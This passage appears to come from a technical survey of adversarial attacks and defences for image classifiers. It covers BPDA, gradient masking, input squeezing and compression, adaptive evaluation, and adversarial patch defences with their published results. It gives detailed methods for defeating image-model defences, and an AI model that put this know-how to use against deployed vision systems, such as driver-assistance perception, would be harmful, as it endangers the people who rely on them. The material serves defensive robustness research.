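BPDA can also use a stand-in other than the identity. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp. The designers' own attack had left a CIFAR-10 network with 50% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). BPDA reduced this to 0%, and to 1% at half the budget. When the designers added adversarial training, they reported 80% accuracy, which BPDA reduced to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less accurate under attack. The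 designers had trained it on examples from their own weaker attack, which did not prepare it for a stronger one.

### When the identity is a good stand-in

The identity is a suitable approximation for an operation whose output stays close to its input. Rounding to 4 bits changes a value by at most 8.5 on the 0-to-255 scale, and JPEG compression at moderate quality also changes the picture little. The identity should also suit non-local means, the filter that Xu and colleagues could not differentiate. It is less promising for rounding a colour photograph to 1 bit, because many values change a lot.

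Randomness in a defence can also make useful gradients harder to find. The 2019 defence ME-Net deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers attacked it using BPDA with the identity as the approximation. When Tramèr and colleagues repeated this attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 35%. They then averaged the gradient over 40 random sets of deletions at each step, which lowered accuracy to 15%.

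They also found that ME-Net's output was often not close to its input. One version returned roughly the picture with the holes still in it. Yet the attack became slightly worse when they used the exact gradient for the deletions and approximated only the reconstruction with the identity. Most of ME-Net's apparent strength had come from attacks failing to average over its randomness, and the poor identity approximation mattered less.

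### Five transformations, including rounding and JPEG

Athalye and colleagues tested BPDA and related techniques on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine were said to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had been proven so. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The attacks were presented at a conference only three months after ICLR, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

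One of the nine defences transforms a photograph before classifying it. It offers five ways of doing so:

- cropping and rescaling;
- reducing the bit depth, which is the same operation as colour rounding;
- JPEG compression;
- dropping random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly;
- "quilting" the picture from small pieces of ordinary images.

The strongest of these kept accuracy above 60% in the designers' tests on ImageNet.

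Athalye and colleagues attacked bit-depth reduction and JPEG using BPDA with the identity function. They attacked cropping using expectation over transformation, and combined the two techniques against the last two defences, which are both random and non-differentiable. Accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0%, and the network assigned the attacker's chosen class every time. The paper gives no separate figures for bit-depth reduction or JPEG. The size of the changes is also uncertain, because the paper gives the root-mean-square budget as 0.05 in its text and 0.005 in a table, which are about 13 and 1.3 on the 0-to-255 scale.

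### A smooth version of JPEG

In *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, Shin and Song (2017) had already attacked JPEG by rebuilding it from differentiable parts. JPEG converts a picture into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and halves the resolution of the colour channels in each direction. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and rewrites each block as 64 frequency components, from broad shading to fine detail. It then divides each component by a number from a table and rounds the result. The numbers are mostly larger for fine detail, so many of those components round to zero. Decoding reverses the steps.

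Of all these operations, only the rounding blocks the gradient. Shin and Song replaced it with

smooth round(x) = round(x) + (x − round(x))³

For x = 2.4 this gives 2 + 0.4³ = 2.064, with a slope of 3 × 0.4² = 0.48. For x = 2.1 it gives 2.001, with a slope of 0.03. The function never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125. Unlike the identity, which has the same slope everywhere, it is steepest near the points halfway between whole numbers, where a small change is most likely to alter the rounded value.

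They used this version in both the forward and backward passes and tested the finished images on real JPEG. The test ran an iterative FGSM attack against a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 7/255 and a chosen target class. JPEG quality runs from 0 to 100, and lower numbers mean stronger compression. The table gives targeted success rates.

| Attack computed for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
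|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four at once | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

Quality 25 looks like an excellent defence against a static attacker, but an attack computed for that quality succeeded about two-thirds of the time. That attack hardly worked at other settings. Keeping the quality setting secret would still help little, as the bottom row shows. Shin and Song attacked all four versions together, giving more weight to those that the attack was not yet fooling. The resulting images fooled the classifier more often at quality 25 than images made for that setting alone, with a slightly larger average L2 distance (4.41 against 4.11).

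Strong compression also cost accuracy without any attack. At quality 25, the network classified 60.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, down from 70.7%.

The identity trick is still used for JPEG, where it is often called the straight-through estimator. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) applies it to protect people's photographs from being used to make deepfakes. The method adds changes that are meant to spoil an image generator's training, and those changes have to survive compression. With a gradient through JPEG, the optimiser moves them into the low and middle frequencies, which compression preserves.

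### What a sound test requires

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences in 2020. Several of them are similar enough to feature squeezing to show how a test of a squeezer can go wrong.

One defence compresses MNIST digits by keeping only their strongest frequency components. Its designers reported accuracy above 75% when an attacker could change 55 pixels, but they had computed the attacks without the compression. The figure was implausible, since changing 25 pixels can make people read a different digit. Every step of the compression was differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues put it in front of the network and ran the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack on the combination. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about as many as for an undefended network.

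Another defence takes a vote among three networks, two of which have low-precision weights and activations of only 2 to 4 bits. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities with 100 steps of PGD, which cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

A third defence compares the network's logits for an image with its logits for noisy copies, much as feature squeezing compares probabilities before and after squeezing. Its designers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Ordinary attacks are easy to detect this way because their images either lie unusually close to a border between classes, as with Carlini-Wagner, or produce unusually high confidence, as with PGD.

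Tramèr and colleagues avoided both by picking an ordinary image of another class and optimising the attacked image until its logits matched that image's. The detector caught 17% of the images made with the simpler version of this attack, and none when the attack also averaged over the noise. The same approach should work against feature squeezing, whose score depends only on the class probabilities.

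In other cases, the designers had run an adaptive attack, but badly. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack. The budget was about 8/255 except in the top row, where it was 0.01, or about 2.6/255.

| Defence | Flaw in the original test | Reported | After a better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble trained to give diverse answers | too few and too small steps | 48.4% | 0% |
| Networks combined by an error-correcting code | unstable arithmetic spoiled the gradient | 57% | under 5% |
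| Only the largest signals in each layer kept, with adversarial training | gradient useful only within a tiny area | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Adversarially trained detectors | loss rewarded changes that did not help the attacker | 30% | 11% |

Tripling the step size cut the diverse ensemble's accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps brought it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a different kind of attack reduced it further.

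A sound test therefore has to attack the whole defence, including any squeezer. It has to use a loss that rises only as the attack gets closer to success, and average over any randomness at every step. The attack should run from several starting points until further steps stop helping, and the tester should also try an attack that works on a different principle. Tramèr and colleagues began with the simplest attack they could and added parts only when it failed, because a simple attack's failure is easier to explain. No single attack worked on all thirteen defences, and they concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing. Even a careful test gives only an upper limit on a defence's accuracy, since someone may find a better attack.

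### Compression that invents plausible detail

Newer compression methods use neural networks to encode and decode pictures. Some are designed only to reproduce the original closely. Others are also designed for realism, so that their outputs look like real photographs. A realistic model may discard the exact texture of a tree's leaves and generate new leaves that look plausible.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) argued that realism makes compression much harder to attack. They compressed and decompressed ImageNet photographs before passing them to a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer, and ran untargeted attacks with an L∞ budget. Two of the compression models, CRDR and MRIC, have a realism setting, which let the researchers vary realism within the same model.

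The attacks differed mainly in how they obtained a gradient. One ignored the compression. Another used BPDA, replacing the compression with the identity function when calculating the gradient, and a third used BPDA with a separate network trained to imitate the compression. A fourth used the compression model's own gradients or, for JPEG, the gradients of a smooth version. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

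| Compression | No attack | Ignored | Identity | Imitation | Own gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 27.16% | 3.18% | 0.02% | 78.72% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 60.76% | 10.01% | 0.24% | 5.19% |
| HiFiC, realistic | 61.53% | 56.84% | 32.19% | 7.98% | 6.65% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.14% | 33.58% | 12.12% | 8.60% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 57.36% | 50.77% | 26.64% | 23.92% |

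Hyperprior is a clear example of gradient masking. A tester who used only its own gradients would have found it almost perfectly robust, but an attack that treated it as the identity function when computing gradients broke it almost completely. Räber and colleagues also found that an attack using random numbers in place of Hyperprior's gradients did about as well as one using the gradients themselves.

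With realistic CRDR, using the model's own gradients did far more damage than using the identity. This is probably because the invented detail makes the output depend on the input in ways that the identity ignores. The attack using the imitation network did almost as much damage as the one using the model's own gradients, but it ran for 100 steps and the others in these columns ran for 10, so the comparison favors it.

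Ten steps are few by the standards Tramèr and colleagues set. Räber and colleagues also ran longer attacks on 5,000 photographs, using CRDR's own gradients.

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
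| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

Realism still helps under these attacks, but both versions lose much of their accuracy. After 400 steps at 4/255, the realistic version kept 31% of its unattacked accuracy and the other version kept 17%. At 8/255, they kept 10% and 3%. Räber and colleagues also saw signs of remaining gradient masking in CRDR, so a better attack might lower these figures further.

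They found a clearer case of masking in a defence that applies JPEG 50 times in a row. When the attacker computed gradients through all 50 passes, accuracy was 67.92%. When the attacker computed them through a single pass and used the result against all 50, accuracy was 7.10%, close to the 5.50% for JPEG applied once.

Adding realistic compression to an adversarially trained network did not help either. Räber and colleagues added it to eleven of the best such networks for ImageNet. At 8/255, the networks' accuracy was between 39% and 51% without compression, and compression lowered it in every case.

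### Compressing before the attack

Evans and colleagues concluded that compression makes attacks easier. Their attacker changes the image after compression, directly before the classifier, and so needs no gradient through JPEG. In the tests by Räber and colleagues, the defender compresses an image that the attacker has already changed. The two results seem opposed but are compatible, because compression can remove only changes made before it runs. That is why compressing after an FGSM attack restored some of the lost accuracy, as described earlier.

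Their explanation is that compression moves an image closer to the borders between classes. For each of 100 correctly classified images, they tested a 61-by-61 grid of altered versions, varied along the gradient and one random direction. As JPEG quality fell from 95 to 10, the network classified fewer of these versions correctly, and the correct class's average lead in the logits shrank. Their mathematical argument is less convincing. It limits how fast the network's output can change, which proves that an attacker must move the image at least a certain distance, but they treat this minimum as proof that the attacker never needs to move it further.

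The size of the effect is also uncertain. On CIFAR-100 with a budget of 0.02, a ResNet-18 classified 28.5% of PGD images correctly, and 22.1% when the images were compressed before the attack. Elsewhere in the paper, the same network did better with compression first (4.73% against 0.01%). On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD was 9.67% without compression and 0.98% with it, but the paper lists a larger budget and more steps for the attack after compression (0.02 and ten steps) than for the ordinary attack (2/255, or about 0.008, and five steps). Compression at quality 25 also lowered this network's accuracy from 80.10% to 66.29% with no attack, so some of the failures after compression would have happened without the attack.

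In both papers, compression lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks. Evans and colleagues tested six on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, and compressing images before a PGD attack lowered accuracy by 4.5 to 8.2 percentage points. Räber and colleagues tested eleven on ImageNet, and compressing images after the attacker had changed them lowered accuracy by 5.1 to 7.8 points. These networks already resist small changes, so they have less to gain from a filter and still lose the useful detail it removes.

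Räber and colleagues studied a squeezer placed directly before the network. The situation that Evans and colleagues studied can arise when a service compresses a photograph for storage and an attacker alters the stored copy before another program classifies it.

### Squeezers as baselines in recent studies

Bit-depth reduction and median blurring now appear mostly as simple baselines for newer defences. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested both on finding stop signs with the detector YOLOv8 and on estimating the distance to the car in front with the model from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. In the distance task, the attacks changed only the area around that car. In the table, higher stop-sign scores and smaller distance errors are better. The distance errors are averages for cars within 20 metres.

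| Task and attack | No processing | Median blur | Bit-depth reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, random noise | 70.49 | 94.64 | 70.17 |
| Stop signs, FGSM | 72.65 | 85.49 | 74.04 |
| Stop signs, Auto-PGD | 95.09 | 98.84 | 93.82 |
| Distance, FGSM | 18.34 m | 17.60 m | 19.47 m |
| Distance, Auto-PGD | 34.45 m | 25.57 m | 28.87 m |

Median blurring improved every result in the table, but a distance estimate that is off by 25 metres for a car less than 20 metres away is still useless for driving. Bit-depth reduction made little difference to the stop-sign scores and increased the distance error under FGSM. Newer methods reduced the distance error much more. Under Auto-PGD, adversarial training on a mixture of attacks cut it to 5.84 metres, and restoring the image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, cut it to 4.98 metres. The diffusion model took one to two seconds per image,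 while simple image processing took about 20 milliseconds.

The stop-sign scores call for caution because Auto-PGD, an iterative attack that should do more damage than FGSM, did far less, and random noise did the most. These results match the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues describe, and the most likely explanation is that the iterative attack was not working properly.

As in the 2026 tests by Zeng and colleagues and by Kaul and colleagues, the attackers ignored the squeezers. They could easily have adapted their attacks, because the identity function can replace bit-depth reduction when computing gradients, and a median blur needs no replacement.

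## What squeezing and other image clean-up do against patches

Xu and colleagues designed their squeezers for changes that are either faint or scattered, but a patch is conspicuous and confined to one area. Simple arithmetic shows how much of a patch the two main squeezers leave in place.

### How much of a patch survives

Rounding leaves black and white unchanged at every bit depth, because 0 and 1 are always permitted levels. Even 1-bit rounding, the coarsest setting, allows a colour pixel to be black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow. An attacker who builds a 42-by-42 patch from these eight colours can choose from about 10¹⁵⁹³ patterns that rounding does not alter.

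If the attacker ignores rounding, moderate settings change the patch only a little. The levels of 3-bit rounding are about 36 apart on the 0-to-255 scale, so no value moves by more than about 18. A shift of that size could cancel a faint change completely, but a patch pixel may differ by 200 from the pixel it replaced.

A 3×3 median filter does little more. For 1,600 of the patch's 1,764 pixels, the whole window lies inside the patch, so the filter can only replace one of the attacker's values with another. Along the sides of the patch, six of the nine values come from the patch, and at the corners four do. If the patch were solid white on a dark background, the filter would remove only its four corner pixels. Removing the whole square would require a window 61 pixels wide, a fifth of the width of an Inception v3 input, which would also erase most of the picture's detail.

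If the attacker instead scattered the same 1,764 changes at random across the image, the median filter would almost always erase all of them. Only about one 3×3 window in three million would contain five or more altered pixels, and the image has about 89,000 windows. This is why median filters did so well against the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

The filter affects fine detail inside a patch. A white block of 2×2 pixels on a black background disappears, because the windows around its pixels contain at most four white values. A 3×3 block loses only its corners. An attacker who knows about the filter can therefore preserve the pattern by making its details slightly larger.

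### Tests on Inception v3

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, compared squeezers and other image processing on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. For each photograph, they computed a LaVAN patch with a random target class and placed it near the border. They stopped each attack after 1,000 iterations, or sooner if the network became 99% confident in a wrong answer. They processed the images only after the attacks had finished, so these attacks were static. The table gives the percentage of images that Inception v3 classified correctly.

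| Processing | No patch | 2% patch | 3% patch | 4% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.61 | 11.00 | 2.79 | 0.78 |
| 3-bit rounding | 72.83 | 13.4 | 3.89 | 1.25 |
| 1-bit rounding | 39.85 | 25.93 | 15.14 | 9.73 |
| 3×3 median | 70.59 | 63.90 | 62.15 | 59.81 |
| Gaussian blur | 61.75 | 59.52 | 57.68 | 55.29 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.04 | 45.00 | 33.72 | 22.04 |

Rounding pixel values to 3 bits did almost nothing against patches. Rounding to 1 bit helped more, but it cut the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by almost half. The median filter lowered that accuracy by five percentage points and restored most of the accuracy lost to patches, which is surprising given how little of a patch it can replace.

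Naseer and colleagues also tested 1,000 images with toaster patches covering 10% of each image. They used only images that the network labelled "toaster" with at least 90% confidence, so the network's accuracy without processing was 0%. Rounding to 3 bits restored none of the correct labels, the median filter restored 49.1% and JPEG restored 45%.

In a third test, Naseer and colleagues used BPDA to compute 2% LaVAN patches against each kind of processing on 1,000 images. The attack produced the chosen label 88% of the time with no defence, 83% with 3-bit rounding, 75% with the median filter and 73.3% with JPEG. A better attack would probably succeed more often, because they gave BPDA no extra iterations and don't mention using the median filter's own gradient, which He and colleagues had used in 2017.

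### Why the median filter stops static patches

The median filter must have spoiled the patch's pattern rather than restored the picture underneath, since nearly all the pixels it produced there came from the attacker's own values. Naseer and colleagues noted that LaVAN patches made for a single image lose their effect with even a small change in position. The filter's good result is therefore probably due largely to the fragility of these patches, though they did not test this directly.

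The other results fit this explanation. Gaussian blur also mixes neighbouring pixels within the patch, and with it the classifier kept 96% of its accuracy on ordinary blurred photographs when attacked with the 2% patch. Rounding to 3 bits changes pixel values without mixing them, and it hardly helped. The BPDA test is the strongest evidence, because patches of the same size succeeded 75% of the time once the attack took the filter into account.

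The toaster patches seem to provide more support. Brown and colleagues' method trains a patch to keep working when rotated or rescaled, and the median filter restored only half of the images with these patches. However, the patches were five times as large. As patches grew from 2% to 4% of the image, accuracy with the median filter fell by about two points for each extra percentage point of area. At that rate, it would be about 47% for a patch covering 10% of the image, close to the 49.1% in the toaster test, so size alone could explain the difference. Running the filter on Karmon and colleagues' smaller patches, which were made to transfer across images and locations, would help to separate the effect of size from that of training.

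### Would the squeezing detector flag a patch?

None of the works discussed here ran Xu and colleagues' detector on a toaster patch or a LaVAN patch. The closest measurements come from Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *NIC*, which introduced the layer-checking detector that later outperformed feature squeezing in Aldahdooh and colleagues' comparison. They tested feature squeezing against three kinds of local change, using 100 altered images per network and static attacks:

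- "dirt", which adds several tiny black rectangles, like specks on a camera lens;
- a rectangle patch, with contents computed separately for each image;
- a Trojan trigger, a small pattern that the attacker has secretly retrained part of the network to recognise.

| Change | Detected on MNIST | Detected on other images |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 96–97% | 89% (ImageNet) |
| Rectangle patch | 71–72% | 82% (ImageNet) |
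| Trojan trigger | 78–82% | 67% (faces) |

The detector found scattered specks more often than solid blocks, as expected from the arithmetic above, though the gap on ImageNet is small for a sample of 100. When Ma and colleagues examined the Trojan images it missed, they found that squeezing had weakened the trigger without eliminating it, so the squeezed copies often kept the attacker's label. Their own detector caught all the altered images in these tests but also wrongly flagged about 15% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

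Ma and colleagues considered Brown and colleagues' patch equivalent to a Trojan trigger for detection purposes, but they did not test a patch. The comparison is imperfect because a Trojan attacker has changed the network, which could make the attacker's label more or less likely to remain after squeezing.

The detection score can also be used to estimate whether the detector would catch a patched image. On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues' detector flags an image if squeezing moves more than about 61% of the probability between classes. If a patch makes the network 99% confident in "toaster", the image escapes detection if "toaster" keeps a probability of at least about 40% in each of the three squeezed copies.

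Two of the squeezers should have little effect on a patch. Rounding to 5 bits changes each value by at most about 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. Non-local means averages only blocks that resemble each other, and a noisy patch probably contains few such blocks. Aldahdooh and colleagues likewise described the squeezers as suited only to small distortions. Most of any effect on a patch should therefore come from the 2×2 median filter.

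In Naseer and colleagues' static test, a 3×3 median filter recovered 82% of the accuracy lost to patches covering 2% of the image. In most of those cases, squeezing presumably changed the predicted probabilities enough to trigger an alarm. If so, the detector would flag most static LaVAN patches and perhaps half or more of the toaster patches. These are rough guesses, since the networks differ and the smaller filter may disturb a patch less.

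An attacker who knows about the detector could include the squeezers among the random transformations used to train the patch. Keeping 40% probability for the target class is a fairly loose requirement. Naseer and colleagues' BPDA attack usually made the target class the network's top prediction after rounding or median filtering. But they attacked one operation at a time and did not try to evade a detector that compares several.

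### Masking the regions that influence the answer

Squeezers apply the same operation to the whole image. Clean-up methods made for patches try to find the patch first, so they can change it drastically and leave the rest of the image alone. Hayes (2018) compared this to removing a watermark from a photograph in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*.

His method starts with a saliency map, which estimates how much each pixel influences the network's answer. It computes the map by guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way through the network. Influential pixels tend to be spread out in an ordinary photograph, but a patch concentrates them in a dense cluster. The method keeps only the pixels above a threshold, cleans up small specks and holes, and discards any connected area that is too small. It then blacks out the areas that remain and classifies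 the image again.

Hayes tested this on 400 ImageNet photographs with VGG-19. The table shows how often the method defeated an attack that had fooled the undefended network. For the targeted attacks, the network had to be at least 90% confident in the chosen class. In the last row, the defender already knows where the patch is and fills in that area from the surrounding pixels.

| Attack | 2% of image | 5% | 10% | 25% |
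|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN, targeted | 98.0% | 93.4% | 67.2% | 15.3% |
| Toaster patch | 95.9% | 76.1% | 53.8% | 9.0% |
| LaVAN, untargeted | 63.0% | 40.3% | 30.1% | 13.6% |
| LaVAN, targeted, location known | 99.2% | 93.4% | 88.0% | 68.5% |

The method did worst against the untargeted attack, which was the weakest. An untargeted attack stops as soon as the label changes, so the patch has less influence on the answer and is harder to find on the map. The last row also shows that finding the patch isn't always enough. A patch covering a quarter of the image hides so much of the picture that filling in the covered area fails almost a third of the time.

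The method also causes errors when there is no attack, reducing VGG-19's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 74.2% to 65.4%. Naseer and colleagues found a larger loss with Inception v3, from 75.61% to 52.77%. Accuracy was higher, at 67.70%, with a 2% patch in the image. They explained that the most influential part of an ordinary photograph is usually the object itself, so the method blacks it out. When there is a patch, the method is more likely to black out the patch instead.

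Hayes then attacked his own defence. Repeating LaVAN on the defended network failed because the mask covered the patch once it became influential, and the attack then received no further information. He therefore scattered the altered pixels so that they would not form a dense cluster. He kept the number of altered pixels at 2% of the image and changed only the area over which they were spread. The attacker had to estimate the thresholds.

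| Area containing the altered pixels | Attack success, no defence | Successful attacks defeated |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 71.1% | 98.0% |
| 5% | 70.8% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| 25% | 74.1% | 29.9% |
| 100% | 80.5% | 4.6% |

Scattered pixels are not a patch in the usual sense, and nobody could print them as a single sticker. But Hayes pointed out that someone who uploads an image file to an online classifier controls the whole file and has no reason to stay within one region. A median filter should remove most of the scattered pixels, so the two defences might complement each other until an attacker optimised against both. Hayes did not test this combination.

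### Smoothing out sharp changes

Naseer and colleagues proposed a defence of their own, local gradients smoothing, which looks for the patch in the picture without consulting the network. Patches usually contain abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The method measures these changes in both directions and combines them into a single number g for each pixel, scaled from 0 to 1 across the image. (This is the gradient of the image's brightness from pixel to pixel, not the gradient of the network's loss.)

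It then divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and sets g to zero in any block where its average is 0.1 or less. This leaves smooth areas unchanged. Elsewhere, it darkens each pixel according to

new value = old value × (1 − λ · g)

where λ sets the strength and the product λ · g cannot exceed 1. With λ = 2.3, a pixel of 200 with g = 0.2 drops to 108, and any pixel with g above about 0.43 turns black. A noisy patch thus becomes a mostly dark square.

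This method worked better against static attacks than any of the squeezers. With it, Inception v3 correctly classified 70.90% of the images with 2% LaVAN patches and 69.37% of those with 4% patches, compared with 71.05% of ordinary photographs processed the same way. It also correctly classified 90.5% of the toaster images. The BPDA attack succeeded 18% of the time against this method, compared with 75% against the median filter and 25.6% against Hayes's masking.

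Naseer and colleagues took the 18% as a sign that the method resists adaptive attackers, arguing that it suppresses almost everything the attacker can do inside a small region. But the identity function is a poor approximation of an operation that turns many pixels black, because the output no longer resembles the input. The 18% could equally be due to the attack following the wrong gradient.

### Attacking through the clean-up

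The second explanation turned out to be right. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, attacked both methods before presenting a defence with a mathematical guarantee. They used an iterative version of FGSM and counted any wrong label as a success. They allowed the patch only in a corner of the image, which made the attack harder.

For gradient smoothing, they included the darkening formula in the gradient calculation. The steps that choose blocks and apply thresholds have no useful gradient, but the formula's gradient was enough to guide the attack. This let the optimiser account for how a sharp edge darkens the pixels around it. For Hayes's masking, they used BPDA with the identity so that the attack does not stall when the mask covers the patch.

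Each defence was tested on the network its designer had used, Inception v3 for smoothing and VGG-19 for masking. The table gives the remaining accuracy.

| Defence | Attack | 42×42 patch (2%) | 52×52 (3%) | 60×60 (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient smoothing | static | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient smoothing | adaptive | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Saliency masking | static | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Saliency masking | adaptive | 13% | 8% | 5% |

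With a patch covering 2% of the image, smoothing did hardly better against the adaptive attack than undefended Inception v3 did in Naseer and colleagues' static test, where its accuracy was 11%. The comparison is approximate because the two tests measured success differently. Chiang and colleagues also got past masking with a better gradient and without scattered pixels, which contradicts Hayes's view that an attacker confined to a small region could not get past his defence.

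### Patches without the usual signs

An attacker can also evade these methods by making a patch that lacks the feature they search for. As described earlier, Subramanya and colleagues trained patches that hardly appear on Grad-CAM heat maps, though their targeted attacks succeeded less often. Hiding the patch did not weaken untargeted attacks. The share of the heat on the patch fell from 50.87% to 2.61%, while the share of images that kept their original label stayed below 0.1%. The patches were also hard to detect on a different kind of map, which is made by covering small parts of the image in turn and measuring how much the classifier's output changes.

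These results show that a patch can control the classifier's answer without standing out much on a saliency map, whereas Hayes's method relies on patches standing out. They do not directly show that such patches would escape Hayes's method, because it uses a different kind of saliency map.

Dutta and Zhang designed their 2025 patches mainly to be invisible to people. Their method, IAP, picks a part of the image that affects the network's output and has enough texture to hide large changes. It starts from the original pixels, penalises changes in smooth areas where people would notice them, and alters pixels' brightness and saturation while trying to preserve their basic colour. The finished patch has less of the noisy, high-contrast look that many clean-up methods search for.

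They reported that these patches made several defences ineffective. The defences they tested included Hayes's masking and newer methods such as Jedi, which looks for areas with unusually high entropy (how unpredictable the pixel values are). The attack was static because they computed the patches on undefended networks, so an attacker could beat the defences that failed without knowing how they work.

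### Repairing the picture after removing the patch

Blacking out a patch may stop the network from giving the attacker's label without restoring the correct one. *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) gives an example in which a patch caused a network to label a picture "toaster". With the patch blacked out, the network labelled the picture "monitor". When an image generator filled in the blacked-out area, the network gave the correct label, "drumstick".

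Jujutsu also checks whether a suspicious region is a patch before repairing it. It finds the region using a saliency map averaged over several noisy copies of the image. The map is then blurred so that a dense cluster stands out more than a single bright pixel. Jujutsu copies the region into an unimportant part of another photograph, which the defender keeps secret. If the network gives both photographs the same label, the region is probably a universal patch. An ordinary object is less likely to override the contents of another picture, especially from an unimportant part of it.

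This check relies on the patch working across different images, which limits what Jujutsu can detect. A LaVAN patch made for a single image usually fails on other photographs, so it should pass the check as harmless. Chen and colleagues excluded such cases by assuming that the attacker wants one patch to work on any input. They tested Jujutsu against adaptive attacks and reported that it could withstand them.

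### Comparing clean-up methods on the same attacks

Patch defences are hard to compare because their designers test them with different attacks, patch sizes and locations. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven defences on the same 94,000 images. Its results are for programs that find pedestrians in a scene, so they may not carry over to classifiers.

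Without a defence, patches meant to hide people lowered the average detection score to 30.7 out of 100. Gradient smoothing raised it to 71.6, well above two newer methods, Jedi (58.9) and the diffusion-based DIFFender (56.2). The best method, NutNet, reached 76.5. But results varied widely, and gradient smoothing scored only 29.6 in its worst case. The method that located patches most accurately did not prevent the most attacks.

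All of these scores are for attacks on undefended detectors. The attacks that Zheng and colleagues adapted got past existing defences to a substantial degree. Defences that used complex or random models held up relatively well, as did those based on properties shared by all patches. PAD, one of the more robust methods, takes about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a moving car.

*The Unseen Adversaries*, a 2026 conference paper about another patch defence, argues that a shortage of shared test images slows the development of defences. It also lists many newer ways of making patches, so a set of test images needs regular updates to remain useful.

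### Cleaning up tokens in a vision transformer

A vision transformer offers another place to remove a patch. Chattopadhyay and colleagues leave the picture unchanged and alter the tokens instead. Their 2026 defence, STRAP-ViT, turns each token into a set of probabilities p with a softmax. It then compares p with q, the average for the same position in ordinary images, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

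divergence = H( (p + q) / 2 ) − H(p) / 2 − H(q) / 2

H is the entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more even. The divergence is 0 if p and q are identical and at most 0.69. For example, if p is (1, 0) and q is (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is about 0.22.

STRAP-ViT selects the tokens that differ most from the average, usually two to eight out of 196. It alters them with a random selection of three operations, applied in random order. One limits the size of the numbers in a token, one shrinks and shifts them, and one applies another softmax. The remaining layers then process the tokens as usual, so the defence needs no training.

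This defence raised ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet images with a toaster-type patch of 40 by 40 pixels, about 3% of the image, from 3.6% to 78.8%. It lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 80.5% to 80.1%. Results for LaVAN patches were similar.

These figures may not be fully reliable. One of the paper's tables lists an accuracy of 100.3%. In another, most of the results for a multi-patch attack are identical to those for a different, single-patch attack. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also say that altering two tokens can cover half of a patch, but two tokens represent at most 512 of the 1,600 pixels in a 40-by-40 patch, which is less than a third.

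They did try an adaptive attack, in which they trained the patch to work under all three operations and required its divergence to stay below the highest value found in the unpatched image. Accuracy fell by no more than 15% from its level on ordinary images. That would be a good result, but they describe the attack only briefly, without a table of results or the number of iterations.

The attack also had to meet a stricter condition than necessary. A 40-by-40 patch overlaps at least nine tokens. If the defence alters only the few most unusual ones, an attacker could make some tokens extremely unusual as decoys and put the harmful pattern in the others. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not report trying this. They also compared STRAP-ViT with gradient smoothing, an older method whose accuracy they listed as 70.6% under a 40-by-40 patch. Six years earlier, Chiang and colleagues had reduced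 that method's accuracy to 14% with a patch of almost the same size on a different network.

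## Defences that prove a patch cannot change the answer

The clean-up methods in the previous section did well in tests until better attacks defeated them. Chiang and colleagues broke two of them in a 2020 paper that also presented the first certified patch defence.

A certificate is a proof about one image and one perturbation budget. For example, it may show that a classifier labels a certain photograph correctly even if an attacker replaces any square of up to 32 by 32 pixels with any contents. The proof covers every such patch without searching for the worst one, so even an attacker who knows the network's parameters and the defence can't find a patch within this budget that makes the label wrong.

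Certified accuracy, the share of test images that have such a proof, is a lower limit on accuracy under attack. An image without a certificate may still be safe, because the method can fail to prove it.

### Bounding every value in the network

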